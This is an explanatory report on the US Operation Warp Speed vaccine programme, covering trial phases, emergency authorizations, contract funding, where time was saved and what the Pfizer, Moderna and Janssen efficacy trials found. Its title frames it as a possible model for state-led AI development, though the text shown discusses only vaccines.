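# Operation Warp Speed and its use as a model for fast state-led AI development with safety testing intact

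## What was Operation Warp Speed?

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government programme to speed the development, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it together from May 2020 to February 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a vaccine scientist from the drug industry, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna, an army logistics commander, led operations. Americans first received a vaccine outside a trial on 14 December 2020, eleven months after the Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the virus.

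Defenders of Operation Warp Speed say its work on vaccines showed that a state can hurry a dangerous or uncertain technology and still wait for safety tests. The programme now comes up in arguments over whether governments should lead a fast effort to build advanced AI. To judge the defenders' claim, readers need to know something about what a vaccine normally goes through before the public receives it.

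### The ordinary route of a vaccine

Vaccine development usually proceeds in stages, with some overlap. The fullest account of how the programme's vaccines moved through these stages is *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor. Researchers first choose a target, the part of the virus that the immune system should learn to recognise, and a candidate vaccine. They then test the candidate on cells and animals for signs of harm and for an immune response that might protect people. Animal studies are an imperfect guide to how a vaccine will affect people, but a company needs evidence of reasonable safety before it starts human trials. It notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and has 30 days to object.

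Human trials have three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and provides initial data on safety, including how side effects change as the dose rises. In Phase 2, investigators test the product in a few dozen to a few hundred people, looking for common short-term side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people, including some at higher risk of infection. For a COVID-19 vaccine, the FDA wanted a Phase 3 trial that randomly assigned participants to receive the vaccine or a placebo, without participants or investigators knowing who received which.

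If the results are good, the company applies for a licence. The FDA reviews the trial data and the manufacturing process, so the company has to make some vaccine during development to show that the process is reliable. Production for the whole population normally comes after that, and the FDA may ask for further studies (Phase 4) once the vaccine is in use. Serious side effects can end development at any stage.

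Vaccine development has traditionally taken more than ten years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* (Golob, Lugogo and colleagues, 2021), a review by University of Michigan physicians. In May 2020, sceptics said that nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years, according to *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), an interview in the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury.

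Some of that time is biologically necessary, because an immune response takes weeks to develop and some side effects are delayed. But much of it has other causes. Companies can spend months reviewing the data from one phase before they begin the next, and two of them told GAO that the phases are done in sequence partly to limit financial risk. Each phase costs more than the one before, and its results help a company decide whether to pay for the next. The usual timetable therefore protects investors as well as patients, and a government willing to lose money can shorten the part that exists to limit financial risk.

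### Licence and emergency authorization

The public first received the programme's vaccines under emergency use authorizations, which are temporary permissions that the FDA can give for unlicensed products once the Secretary of Health and Human Services has declared an emergency. The statutory standard is fairly low. There must be evidence that the product may be effective, and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks.

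This can mean little, as became clear in August 2020, when the FDA authorised convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of people who had recovered from COVID-19, for hospital patients. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* reports that the agency found the plasma may make the illness less severe or shorter. The authorisation was later narrowed to plasma with high levels of antibodies, according to Perna's testimony to a Senate committee, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021).

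For vaccines, which are given to millions of healthy people, the FDA's guidance set requirements well beyond those in the statute. The agency wanted Phase 3 trial data showing safety and effectiveness "in a clear and compelling manner", along with adequate information on manufacturing. It also expected the company to go on to seek a full licence.

The authorisations still differed from licences mainly in the length of observation. A licence application typically includes safety data on all participants for at least six months after their last dose. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines after a median follow-up of about two months. GAO cites the FDA's view that most adverse events appear within six weeks of vaccination, which makes the shorter period defensible, though it cannot reveal harms that take longer to emerge or are too rare for a trial to detect. The trials continued after the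 authorisations.

### The programme

President Donald Trump announced the programme at the White House on 15 May 2020. Slaoui, its chief adviser, had run the vaccine division at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Perna, its chief operating officer, was a four-star general who had led the US Army Materiel Command. Both reported to the secretaries of HHS and Defense. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Operation Warp Speed’s $18 Billion Sprint for a Vaccine* describes the programme as a way of coordinating existing agencies and private companies, with more than 600 people from HHS and 90 from the Department of Defense. The name came from *Star Trek*, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, worried that it suggested recklessness.

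Slaoui's appointment also drew criticism because he joined as an outside contractor on a salary of one dollar, so the federal rules on disclosing and selling shares did not apply to him. He promised to sell his shares in Moderna, which the programme funded, but kept a stake worth millions in GSK, a partner in another of the vaccines. He pledged to give any gains on the GSK stake to the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, and said he had stayed out of the negotiations with both firms.

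The stated goal was to produce and deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021, but it set no date for the last. Perna testified that the aim was to have tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough to vaccinate 300 million Americans by the middle of 2021. Since five of the six vaccines needed two shots, that could mean nearly twice as many doses. HHS said that steps would run at the same time rather than be eliminated, which "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". Most of the case for using the programme as a model depends on that claim being true.

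Officials narrowed more than 100 vaccines in development around the world to 14 for closer review. To win support, a candidate needed good animal data or early human data and had to be able to enter a large Phase 3 trial between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials planned to back two candidates on each of four platforms (reusable ways of making vaccines) so that the failure of one product or technology would not end the whole effort. In the end, they backed six candidates on three platforms.

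All six were meant to teach the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. They differed in how the body comes to meet it:

- **Messenger RNA (mRNA).** A droplet of fat carries genetic instructions into the cell, and the cell makes the spike protein itself.
- **Viral vector.** A cold virus, altered so that it cannot reproduce, delivers the instructions as DNA.
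- **Protein subunit.** The injection contains the purified spike protein, together with an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. Hepatitis B vaccines work in this way.

None of these methods requires growing the coronavirus, so they saved time and removed a hazard. The first two had not yet produced a vaccine licensed in the United States. The table lists the six candidates in GAO's report and their outcomes.

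| Developer | Platform | Fate in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Emergency authorization 11 December 2020; licence August 2021 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Emergency authorization 18 December 2020; licence January 2022 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Emergency authorization February 2021, ended 2023 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | Never authorised |
| Novavax | Protein subunit | Emergency authorization July 2022; licence May 2025 |
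| Sanofi/GSK | Protein subunit | Never authorised |

Backing several vaccine technologies mattered because the one with the longest record was the slowest, and a government that had backed only that one would have waited much longer for a vaccine. When the government dropped the programme's name in early 2021, both authorised mRNA vaccines were already in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) still listed the Sanofi/GSK vaccine, which used the older technology, in early trials.

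The programme's share of the credit for Pfizer's vaccine, the first to be authorised, is debatable. Pfizer paid for its own development and testing, and the government promised to buy doses if the FDA authorised them. Slaoui told BioCentury that the programme's contribution to Pfizer's effort was "90%" a financial incentive to take the risk. The programme paid most or all of the other five companies' costs and had the final say on their trials. Moderna's vaccine, authorised a week after Pfizer's, is therefore better evidence of what the full arrangement could do.

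### Doses and dollars

The programme delivered its first vaccines on time but supplied far fewer doses than planned. The first shots were given a little over two weeks before the January target, using two vaccines that had each shown about 95 percent efficacy in trials. At the launch Slaoui had spoken of a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, and as late as October an HHS official promised more than 100 million. By Perna's count, a little over 20 million had been delivered by the end of December. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the programme's 300 million target and about 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were under contract to supply by the end of March.

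Manufacturing problems caused the shortfall. Most of the world's vaccine capacity was already in use before the pandemic, and too few plants could fill vials under sterile conditions. One manufacturer told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had once shipped within a week. Experienced production managers were hard to hire. Time reported that Pfizer cut its 2020 forecast to 50 million doses worldwide, about half its earlier estimate, with about 20 million of those going to the United States.

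Vaccination was also slow. The programme shipped vaccine to addresses the states had chosen and left the injections to the states. By mid-January 2021 about 11.5 million people had received a shot, and Slaoui conceded that vaccination was running at a third to a half of the planned rate. He thought it had been right to leave vaccination to the states but that they perhaps needed more support. Production and delivery, which money and military logistics were supposed to speed up, therefore fell further behind schedule than the clinical trials did.

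Estimates of the cost range from about $13 billion to more than $30 billion, largely because they count different things at different dates. GAO's figure of roughly $13 billion is what the two departments had obligated (legally committed) by 31 December 2020 to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines. The often-quoted $18 billion has two meanings. In October 2020, Bloomberg Businessweek put the programme's overall budget at "as much as $18 billion", when vaccine contracts came to just over $12 billion. In May 2021, Golob and colleagues used $18 billion for the money that the government had provided to develop vaccines and to buy doses before the trials were complete. Their figure fits the contracts for the six candidates that the Congressional Research Service listed on 1 March 2021, which total about $18.2 billion.

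Most of the growth after that autumn came from buying more of the vaccines that worked. Pfizer's contract, for instance, rose from $1.95 billion for 100 million doses in July 2020 to $5.97 billion for 300 million the following March. Perna's February 2021 total of more than $31 billion in contracts also includes treatments and supplies. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) reports that HHS had obligated $25.1 billion for vaccine research, manufacture, purchase and distribution by the end of May 2021, out of $40.2 billion it had set aside. The $13 billion is probably the closest of these figures to the cost of developing the vaccines and making the first doses, though it too includes orders for finished doses and leaves out what Pfizer spent of its own money.

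## Where did the time savings come from?

*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of the programme, reports that it cut the usual ten-year timetable for a vaccine to ten months. Several factors combined to save this much time. Companies started their factories before the trials had finished and waited less between trials, and the government paid for much of this. They also drew on research done years before the pandemic. How much each factor contributed matters to a government that wants to repeat the result, because it can pay for factories at short notice but cannot quickly produce years of earlier research.

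### Starting the factories early

The programme paid for at-risk manufacturing, in which companies begin large-scale production before anyone knows whether their vaccines work, without waiting for FDA approval. GAO found that five of the six companies had begun commercial-scale production by January 2021, when the FDA had authorised only two of the vaccines.

Suppose the trial takes T months, and preparing a plant and making the first large supply takes P months. If the company does one after the other, the public waits T + P months. If it does both at once, the public waits only the longer of T and P, so the time saved is the shorter of the two.

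Moderna's Phase 3 trial began on 27 July 2020 and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so testing and review took a little under five months. If production takes eight months, starting it at the same time as the trial means doses arrive after eight months instead of about 13, which saves about five. If production takes only three months, doses arrive after about five months instead of eight, which saves three.

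Shortening the trial saves no time when production runs alongside it and takes longer. If production took eight months, a company that cut its trial from five months to three would lose two months of evidence and still have no large supply until month eight. Only production would be on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date.

In practice, a factory produces doses continuously, so the first are ready long before the last. Perna testified that millions of doses were available within 24 hours of authorization. For the people who received those doses, the trial took longer than production, so a shorter trial would have vaccinated them sooner. Production was the longer step for most Americans, who were still waiting in the spring of 2021. Political leaders therefore had something to gain from cutting the trials short, but only for the relatively small number of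 people the first doses could cover.

The saving also depends on when production starts. If it starts two months into the trial in the example above, the doses arrive in month ten and the saving shrinks from five months to three. The government therefore had to commit its money before it could learn much from the trials. The dates HHS gives for its agreements suggest that it mostly did. It announced AstraZeneca's agreement in May, more than three months before the company's American Phase 3 trial began, and Johnson & Johnson's manufacturing contract in early August, almost seven weeks before its trial. Pfizer's came five days before its trial. Moderna's main manufacturing contract came two weeks after its trial had started, though an April agreement had already put some money into its production.

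### Shorter waits between trials

Most of the time in ordinary vaccine development goes to steps other than injecting people, such as reviewing data between trial phases. One company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing Phase 2 data and would meet the FDA to discuss its plan before starting Phase 3. For its COVID-19 vaccine, it reviewed the data and started Phase 3 within three weeks.

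That saves about 23 weeks. By comparison, Pfizer's vaccine took less than 20 weeks to go from the start of Phase 3 to authorization. Shortening a gap between trials reduces the total development time by the same amount, whereas speeding up manufacturing doesn't help if the trial results aren't ready. The figure is one unnamed company's estimate of its own usual practice, so it would be unwise to apply it to all six. But long reviews were not unique to that company, and this was plausibly one of the largest savings in the programme.

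Companies also ran trial phases and some animal studies in parallel, which raises questions about safety as well as speed. Preparing early for the largest trials raises fewer questions. According to Perna, federal money allowed companies to prepare their Phase 3 sites while they were still filing the paperwork for Phase 1, so the Phase 3 trials could begin as soon as the FDA agreed. The Department of Veterans Affairs helped recruit volunteers through its medical centres. Perna compared this with the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when vaccine developers took 12 months to get from the first human trials to Phase 3, even though they had animal data before the outbreak. COVID-19 vaccine developers got from the first human trials to Phase 3 between March and July 2020.

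The trials were also faster because they were large. They were event-driven, meaning that investigators analyse the results once a set number of participants have fallen ill, so the wait depends on how many people are enrolled and how fast the disease is spreading around them. Suppose a trial of 30,000 people, half of them on placebo, needs 150 illnesses and, for simplicity, that nearly all of these occur in the placebo group. If 0.5 percent of that group fall ill each month, there are 75 cases a month and the trial is ready for analysis in two months. If only 0.1 percent fall ill each month, it takes ten months. Doubling the number of participants halves the wait in either case.

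The programme sped up its trials by enrolling more people and using daily forecasts of the epidemic to choose sites. Perna reported trials of 30,000 to 50,000 people each, far more than usual. The larger trials also gave the FDA more data on side effects, so this is probably the programme's best example of money buying both speed and safety. But the speed also depended on the virus continuing to spread quickly, which planners did not control.

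### Building on older work

Finding a vaccine target took almost no time because government scientists at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had already studied the related virus that causes SARS. They had a target within hours of the report of the new virus's genetic sequence, according to *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine*, a Stanford teaching case (Thiagaraj and Schulman, 2021). They used their earlier work to design a stabilised form of the new virus's spike protein. The National Institutes of Health signed 21 licences with companies that wanted to use this kind of technology.

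The companies also used platforms they had developed for earlier products, and what a company learns about manufacturing and side effects from one product partly applies to others made the same way. All six told GAO that they had drawn on earlier experience for steps they would normally carry out from scratch. One decided that it did not need separate animal toxicology studies for its COVID-19 vaccine because more than ten such studies of other vaccines made the same way had raised no safety concerns. Johnson & Johnson had used its viral vector in an Ebola vaccine approved in Europe. Moderna had no approved products, but by 2019 it had 12 candidates in clinical trials, including five vaccines.

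In June 2020 the FDA issued guidance on how companies could develop COVID-19 vaccines faster. The guidance let companies use data from similar products made on a well-understood platform, as far as law and science allowed. In an earlier draft of the 2025 study, D'Souza and Snyder describe frequent and sometimes informal contact between the agency and companies in place of the usual formal exchanges. They also describe one case in which guidance took two weeks to prepare instead of the usual year.

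D'Souza and Snyder doubt that the FDA could work like this all the time, because it moved quickly by putting COVID-19 vaccines first and leaving other products to wait. They also note that a regulator that works so closely with companies may begin to adopt the companies' point of view. They think this danger was smaller in 2020 because the press and public were watching.

Hurrying also had a less obvious drawback in the choice of dose. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest dose that worked, so it chose one that people tolerated and that had the best chance of success, knowing that it might be larger than necessary. That was sensible for the trial, but if a smaller dose would have worked, the company was using up scarce vaccine that could have gone to other people.

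### Supplies, buildings and staff

The government also tried to remove obstacles that money alone would not remove quickly. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets federal agencies attach a priority rating to a contract, which requires the supplier to fill it before unrated orders if necessary to meet the delivery date. This priority was valuable because some materials took months to arrive. GAO reports that officials had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020.

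A priority rating moves a buyer ahead of other customers but doesn't increase the supply, so the programme also paid suppliers to expand. HHS lists $204 million for the glassmaker Corning to add capacity for about 164 million vials a year, and $31 million for Cytiva, which makes the liquids, bags and vessels in which manufacturers grow vaccine ingredients. The programme spent heavily on shared plants too, including a $628 million order with Emergent BioSolutions, whose Baltimore factory later contaminated millions of doses. HHS intended such capacity to serve whichever vaccine succeeded, if the product allowed it, which made the spending less risky than building factories that each suited only one vaccine.

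The government also helped in smaller, specific ways. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw a project that added two production suites at one site, and supervised seven other agreements to expand capacity. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians and engineers who had to install and certify equipment made abroad. The Department of Defense was asked for 16 of its own people to work at two plants that could not find enough quality-control staff, and they were still there in January 2021. Sixteen is a tiny number for a programme of this size, but a plant that lacks quality-control staff may be unable to release what it makes.

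GAO does not say how many weeks any of these measures saved. They mostly affected how many doses arrived, and at best they kept the shortage from being worse, since the programme still fell far short of its production target. They probably had little effect on the date of the first injection, because finished doses were already waiting when the FDA authorised their use.

### What the government paid for

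The government's two main ways to pay were what economists call push funding, which covers a company's costs whether or not it succeeds, and pull funding, which rewards success. An advance purchase agreement is a form of pull funding in which the buyer promises, before the trial results are known, to buy a set number of doses at a set price if the regulator authorises the product.

The table shows the Congressional Research Service's list of the main contracts as of 1 March 2021. The price per dose is the contract value divided by the number of doses.

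| Company | Doses | Contract for doses | Separate development award | Price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 300 million | $5.97 billion | None | $19.90 |
| Moderna | 300 million | $4.94 billion | $954 million | $16.47 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | 300 million | $1.2 billion | None listed | $4.00 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 100 million | $1 billion | $456 million | $10.00 |
| Novavax | 100 million | $1.6 billion | None listed | $16.00 |
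| Sanofi/GSK | 100 million | $2.04 billion | $30.8 million | $20.40 |

The prices are only roughly comparable, because a contract for doses could also pay for other things. HHS describes the $2 billion for Sanofi and GSK as support for clinical trials as well as manufacturing, and Novavax's $1.6 billion as funding for a large manufacturing project, with the government owning the doses produced. So the "none listed" entries do not mean that a company carried its own risk. D'Souza and Snyder count Pfizer as the only one of the six that took no push funding.

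Pfizer's July 2020 agreement was close to a pure purchase, conditional on a successful Phase 3 trial and the FDA's permission. If the trial had failed, Pfizer would have had to cover its own research costs.

Moderna's arrangement shifted much more of the risk to taxpayers. HHS offered the company up to $483 million in April 2020 and another $472 million in July for late-stage development, including an expanded Phase 3 trial. The government then contracted to buy doses. If the vaccine had failed, the government would have lost the development money and whatever it had spent on production.

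The two deals cost the government almost the same per dose. Moderna's development award and purchase contract total $5.89 billion, or $19.65 per dose for 300 million doses, compared with $19.90 per dose for Pfizer. Thiagaraj and Schulman say that Moderna charged the United States less in recognition of the federal investment. The government paid Moderna earlier than Pfizer, and risked getting nothing for the early payment.

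Accounts differ on why Pfizer refused development money. Thiagaraj and Schulman report that the company said it wanted to avoid federal bureaucracy. D'Souza and Snyder presume that it wanted to keep the government from acquiring any claim on its intellectual property. That worry had some basis. Thiagaraj and Schulman note that the programme's contracts gave the government the right to use the technology royalty-free and to make companies license their vaccines abroad, though they saw no sign that the government planned to use these powers.

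Relying on purchase promises alone would have been expensive for the government. D’Souza and Snyder give an example with five companies, each facing $1 billion in upfront costs, whose chances of success are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The company with the lowest chance will take part only if success pays $10 billion, since it expects to collect one time in ten. If the government offers every company the same prize, it must offer $10 billion to all five. On average 1.5 of them succeed, so the government should expect to pay $15 billion. Paying all five companies' upfront costs directly would cost $5 billion.

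Direct payment also has weaknesses. Companies may exaggerate their costs or take the money for projects they don't much believe in, and they have less reason to deliver once their costs are covered. A compromise is to pay 85 percent of the costs directly and let companies recover the rest through a prize. In the example, this costs $6.5 billion, with $4.25 billion in direct payments and $2.25 billion in expected prize costs. Using their own model, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that buyers who want vaccine quickly should fund manufacturing capacity directly and take on most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for speed.

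The bargain also included protection from lawsuits. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to shield those who make, distribute or administer emergency products from injury claims, except for wilful misconduct. The secretary issued a declaration covering COVID-19 products in March 2020. People who believe a vaccine has seriously injured them can apply to a federal compensation fund.

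The companies' legal protection does not fit easily with HHS's statement that the programme increased the financial risk but not the product risk. Buying doses early does fit, since the worst outcome is waste. Legal protection does not change the chance of injury, but it moves much of the cost of an injury from the company to the injured person and the government. The company then has less financial reason to look hard for harm, and the public has to rely more on the FDA.

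The terms of the deals were also hard for outsiders to examine. GAO reports that about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 went through "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts negotiated project by project. Thiagaraj and Schulman report a complaint from Senate oversight hearings that the programme did not disclose how it chose companies, how it set the size of each award or what conditions it attached. They think the secrecy fed rumours and made some people less willing to be vaccinated, but they also wonder whether the programme would have picked anything as risky as mRNA through a more open process.

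### Why six candidates?

Most vaccine candidates fail, so the programme needed several. If six candidates each have an independent 30 percent chance of success, the probability that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, which leaves an 88 percent chance that at least one works.

The chances are not independent, however, because two vaccines made in the same way may fail for the same reason. Suppose a platform has a 50 percent chance of suiting the virus, and each candidate on a suitable platform has a 60 percent chance of working. Each candidate still has a 30 percent chance overall. If all six share one platform, the probability of at least one success is only about 50 percent, because they all fail if the platform is unsuitable. Spreading the same six over three platforms, two on each, raises the probability to about 80 percent.

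*Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) models the chances of success for 20 leading vaccine candidates, allowing for the possibility that no vaccine works, that a platform fails, or that a single product fails. According to D'Souza and Snyder's report of the results, the four most promising candidates each had a 29 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 75 percent. But three of the four used inactivated virus, and accounting for that lowered the figure to 63 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22 percent chance by itself.

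Private companies may not produce this variety on their own. If every successful vaccine earns about the same, too many companies will choose the methods that look most likely to work, and too few will try the others. A government buyer can correct for this. Two of the six vaccine candidates the programme backed used mRNA, at a time when some experts thought the technology had close to zero chance of working.

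Some economists wanted to spend far more. In 2020, Athey and others proposed that the United States spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. The last additions to a portfolio of 20 had an 8 or 9 percent chance of success each and raised the overall probability of success by less than half a percentage point. If success brings a trillion-dollar benefit, an increase of half a percentage point is worth $5 billion.

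The outcome was better than these estimates implied. If each candidate had a 30 percent chance, fewer than two of the six would succeed on average, but the FDA eventually authorised four. The programme may have chosen well or been lucky, or the estimates may have been too low for a virus that turned out to be a fairly easy target. One pandemic is not enough to tell, so it would be risky to plan the next programme on the assumption that two-thirds of the candidates will work.

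### When wasted doses are worth buying

Money spent on early doses is lost if the vaccine fails. If the vaccine succeeds, the government needed the doses anyway and has gained time. So the purchase is worthwhile when the chance of success times the value of the time gained exceeds the chance of failure times the cost of the doses. For a vaccine with a 30 percent chance of success, the time gained has to be worth at least 2.3 times that cost.

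Buying vaccine doses before knowing whether they work is easy to justify in a pandemic. Ahuja and colleagues, quoted by D'Souza and Snyder, estimated that having the programme's production capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States, or about $4.3 billion a day. Spending $2 billion on early doses of a single vaccine with a 30 percent chance of working breaks even if success saves time worth about $4.7 billion, which is a little over one day at that rate. Even if one company's doses supplied only a tenth of the benefit, saving eleven days would be enough.

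The actual losses look modest by the same measure. The FDA never authorised the AstraZeneca or Sanofi/GSK vaccines, and their contracts came to about $3.3 billion, less than the estimated value of a single day. Doubling the programme's capacity would have raised the value of a three-month gain to $560 billion. The added capacity would have been worth less than the original capacity, but still far more than it would have cost.

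These numbers warrant caution. The three months is an unmeasured assumption about how much time early manufacturing saved, chosen to be conservative. The benefit of each vaccine also depends on the others, since a second successful vaccine is worth less to a country that already has one. And the economists were themselves advocates for vaccine spending. One of them, Alex Tabarrok, wrote in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that they urged rich countries to spend $100 billion or more on vaccine capacity and met "sticker shock" everywhere they went.

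The money could also have been spent on other things. Congress provided almost $10 billion, and the programme reached its $18 billion budget partly by taking funds from elsewhere. D'Souza and Snyder mention $6 billion from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, which had been meant for protective equipment and ventilators. None of these objections comes close to reversing the conclusion. The estimated benefit is more than 20 times the budget, so the early spending would have paid for itself even if the true benefit were a tenth as large. But the case depends on delay being enormously harmful. Where waiting does little harm, the same calculation would favour finishing the trial before building the factory.

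### How much was the programme's doing?

Operation Warp Speed deserves credit only for how much sooner the vaccines came because of it, which is much harder to establish than the value of the vaccines themselves. Admirers of the programme tend to credit it with that full value. American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*, which presents the programme as a triumph of industrial policy, says that it saved millions of lives. D'Souza and Snyder cite a more modest estimate that the vaccines had saved 140,000 American lives within six months and produced nearly $2 trillion in economic benefits.

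Vaccine development was well under way before Operation Warp Speed existed. Moderna gave the first volunteers its vaccine on 16 March 2020, two months before Trump announced the programme. HHS had promised money to Johnson & Johnson in March and to Moderna in April through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency set up in 2006 to prepare for such emergencies. HHS's history of the programme includes these awards, but they did not depend on it, so they are evidence for early public funding rather than for Warp Speed itself.

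Pfizer is the hardest case for those who credit the programme with the time savings. It took no federal development money, yet its Phase 3 trial began on the same day as Moderna's, and the FDA authorised its vaccine a week before Moderna's. The federal purchase agreement came only five days before the trial started, which is too little time to organise a trial of tens of thousands of people. The promise of a buyer may well have encouraged Pfizer to make more doses sooner, as Slaoui argued, but it probably did little to speed up the research.

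Pfizer's success suggests that a large company with a ready technology and plenty of capital could match the programme's pace without its direct support. It does not show that the market would have managed without governments. BioNTech, the German company that developed the vaccine with Pfizer, received $445 million from the German government. Both companies also benefited from decades of work on mRNA, and all the American trials benefited from an epidemic that quickly infected enough participants.

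Moderna, by contrast, had never brought a product to market, and D'Souza and Snyder doubt that a company of its size could have quickly raised enough money to run such large trials and build the production capacity. The programme and the awards before it paid for both. Without that money, Moderna would probably have had to find a partner, run a smaller trial or move more slowly. Any of these could have delayed it by months, though there is no way to know how many.

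The Congressional Research Service's *Supply Chain Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing* cites press reports that Moderna expected to have 20 million doses by the end of 2020, about as many as Pfizer planned to send to the United States. By March 2021 the government had ordered 300 million doses from each. Without the programme and Moderna's doses, the United States might still have seen its first vaccination in December 2020, or very close to it, but it would have had perhaps half as much vaccine that winter and no alternative if Pfizer's had run into problems.

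## Were the safety trials kept intact?

The companies kept their largest trials whole but shortened the steps before and after them. Some began injecting people before finishing their animal studies, and the FDA authorised vaccines after about two months of follow-up, instead of the six months normally included in a licence application. HHS's claim that the programme added financial risk but no "product risk" therefore holds up well for the evidence that the vaccines worked, but less well for the evidence on harm. The claim also leaves out the volunteers, who entered trials with less animal data than usual.

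Some experts said in advance what they would count as cutting corners. Contagion's *'Warp Speed,' Without Cutting Corners on Safety* (2020) reports the conditions that Nicole Lurie, a former head of emergency preparedness at HHS, and her co-authors set that summer. They wanted strong evidence that a vaccine was safe and effective, including in older people and people with underlying illnesses. They also wanted anyone who took a vaccine before it was licensed to give informed consent, and the authorities to watch closely for harm afterwards. Lurie feared that a premature authorization would destroy confidence in vaccines generally and cause more deaths than it prevented.

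### What the FDA required

Vaccine efficacy compares the attack rates in the two halves of a trial, the attack rate being the share of a group that falls ill:

efficacy = 1 − (attack rate with vaccine ÷ attack rate with placebo)

If 1 percent of the placebo group and 0.4 percent of the vaccine group fall ill, the vaccine's efficacy is 60 percent, meaning it prevented six of every ten illnesses that would otherwise have occurred.

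In its June 2020 guidance, the FDA said it expected a vaccine to show efficacy of at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and it narrows as cases accumulate. The second condition guarded against a small trial producing a high estimate by luck.

If two groups of equal size have 60 cases between them, 20 with the vaccine and 40 with the placebo, the estimated efficacy is 50 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 14 to 71 percent, so the vaccine fails. With 150 cases split in the same proportion, the interval runs from about 30 to 64 percent. A borderline vaccine therefore needed roughly 150 cases to have a chance of passing, close to the 151 Moderna planned to collect, while a much better vaccine could pass with far fewer.

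### What the trials found

Pfizer randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over to two injections of either vaccine or salt water, at 152 sites in six countries. It had planned for 30,000 people but later enlarged the trial, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper from German and Austrian allergy societies. The trial counted a case only if the person had a positive test and at least one symptom, such as fever or a new cough, and the illness began at least seven days after the second dose.

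Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, 8 of 17,411 in the vaccine group fell ill, compared with 162 of 17,511 in the placebo group. Those rates, 0.046 percent and 0.93 percent, give an efficacy of 95 percent. If the vaccine had had no effect, the 170 cases would have split about evenly between the two groups.

Moderna's result was almost the same. In its trial of 30,420 volunteers, 11 people in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group had confirmed symptomatic illness (University of Washington, 2021). That is an efficacy of 94.1 percent, and *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase* (El Sahly, Baden and colleagues, 2021) gives the same figure for this first analysis. All 30 severe cases, one of them fatal, were in the placebo group.

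Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that developed its vaccine, tested a single dose in eight countries and counted only moderate or worse cases of Covid-19. The trial had two main measures, one counting cases from 14 days after the injection and the other from 28 days after.

| Trial | Participants | Cases with vaccine | Cases with placebo | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
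| Pfizer/BioNTech | 43,448 | 8 | 162 | 95.0% | 90.3–97.6% |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 11 | 185 | 94.1% | 89.3–96.8% |
| Janssen, from day 14 | 43,783 | 116 | 348 | 66.9% | 59.0–73.4% |
| Janssen, from day 28 | 43,783 | 66 | 193 | 66.1% | 55.0–74.8% |

The participant counts for Pfizer and Janssen cover everyone who received an injection, while the case counts come from the smaller groups used to measure efficacy.

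Janssen's lower figure is not directly comparable with the other two because its trial ran later, used one dose instead of two, and took place partly where the virus had changed. In South Africa, a newer variant caused 86 of the 91 cases that had a genetic sequence. All three vaccines were still well above the FDA's lower limit of 30 percent.

### Why cases can come quickly and follow-up cannot

An event-driven trial can finish quickly and still produce a strong efficacy result, because the strength of the result depends on the number of cases, not on how long they take to occur. A trial with 15,000 people in each group and a vaccine that is 60 percent effective reaches 151 cases in about six weeks if 0.5 percent of the placebo group falls ill each month. At a tenth of that rate, it takes more than 14 months. Both trials provide about equally strong evidence that the vaccine prevents illness,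 although the longer one also shows more about how long protection lasts.

Real trials take somewhat longer than this because early illnesses do not count. Pfizer excluded illnesses that began less than seven days after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result for the first four weeks.

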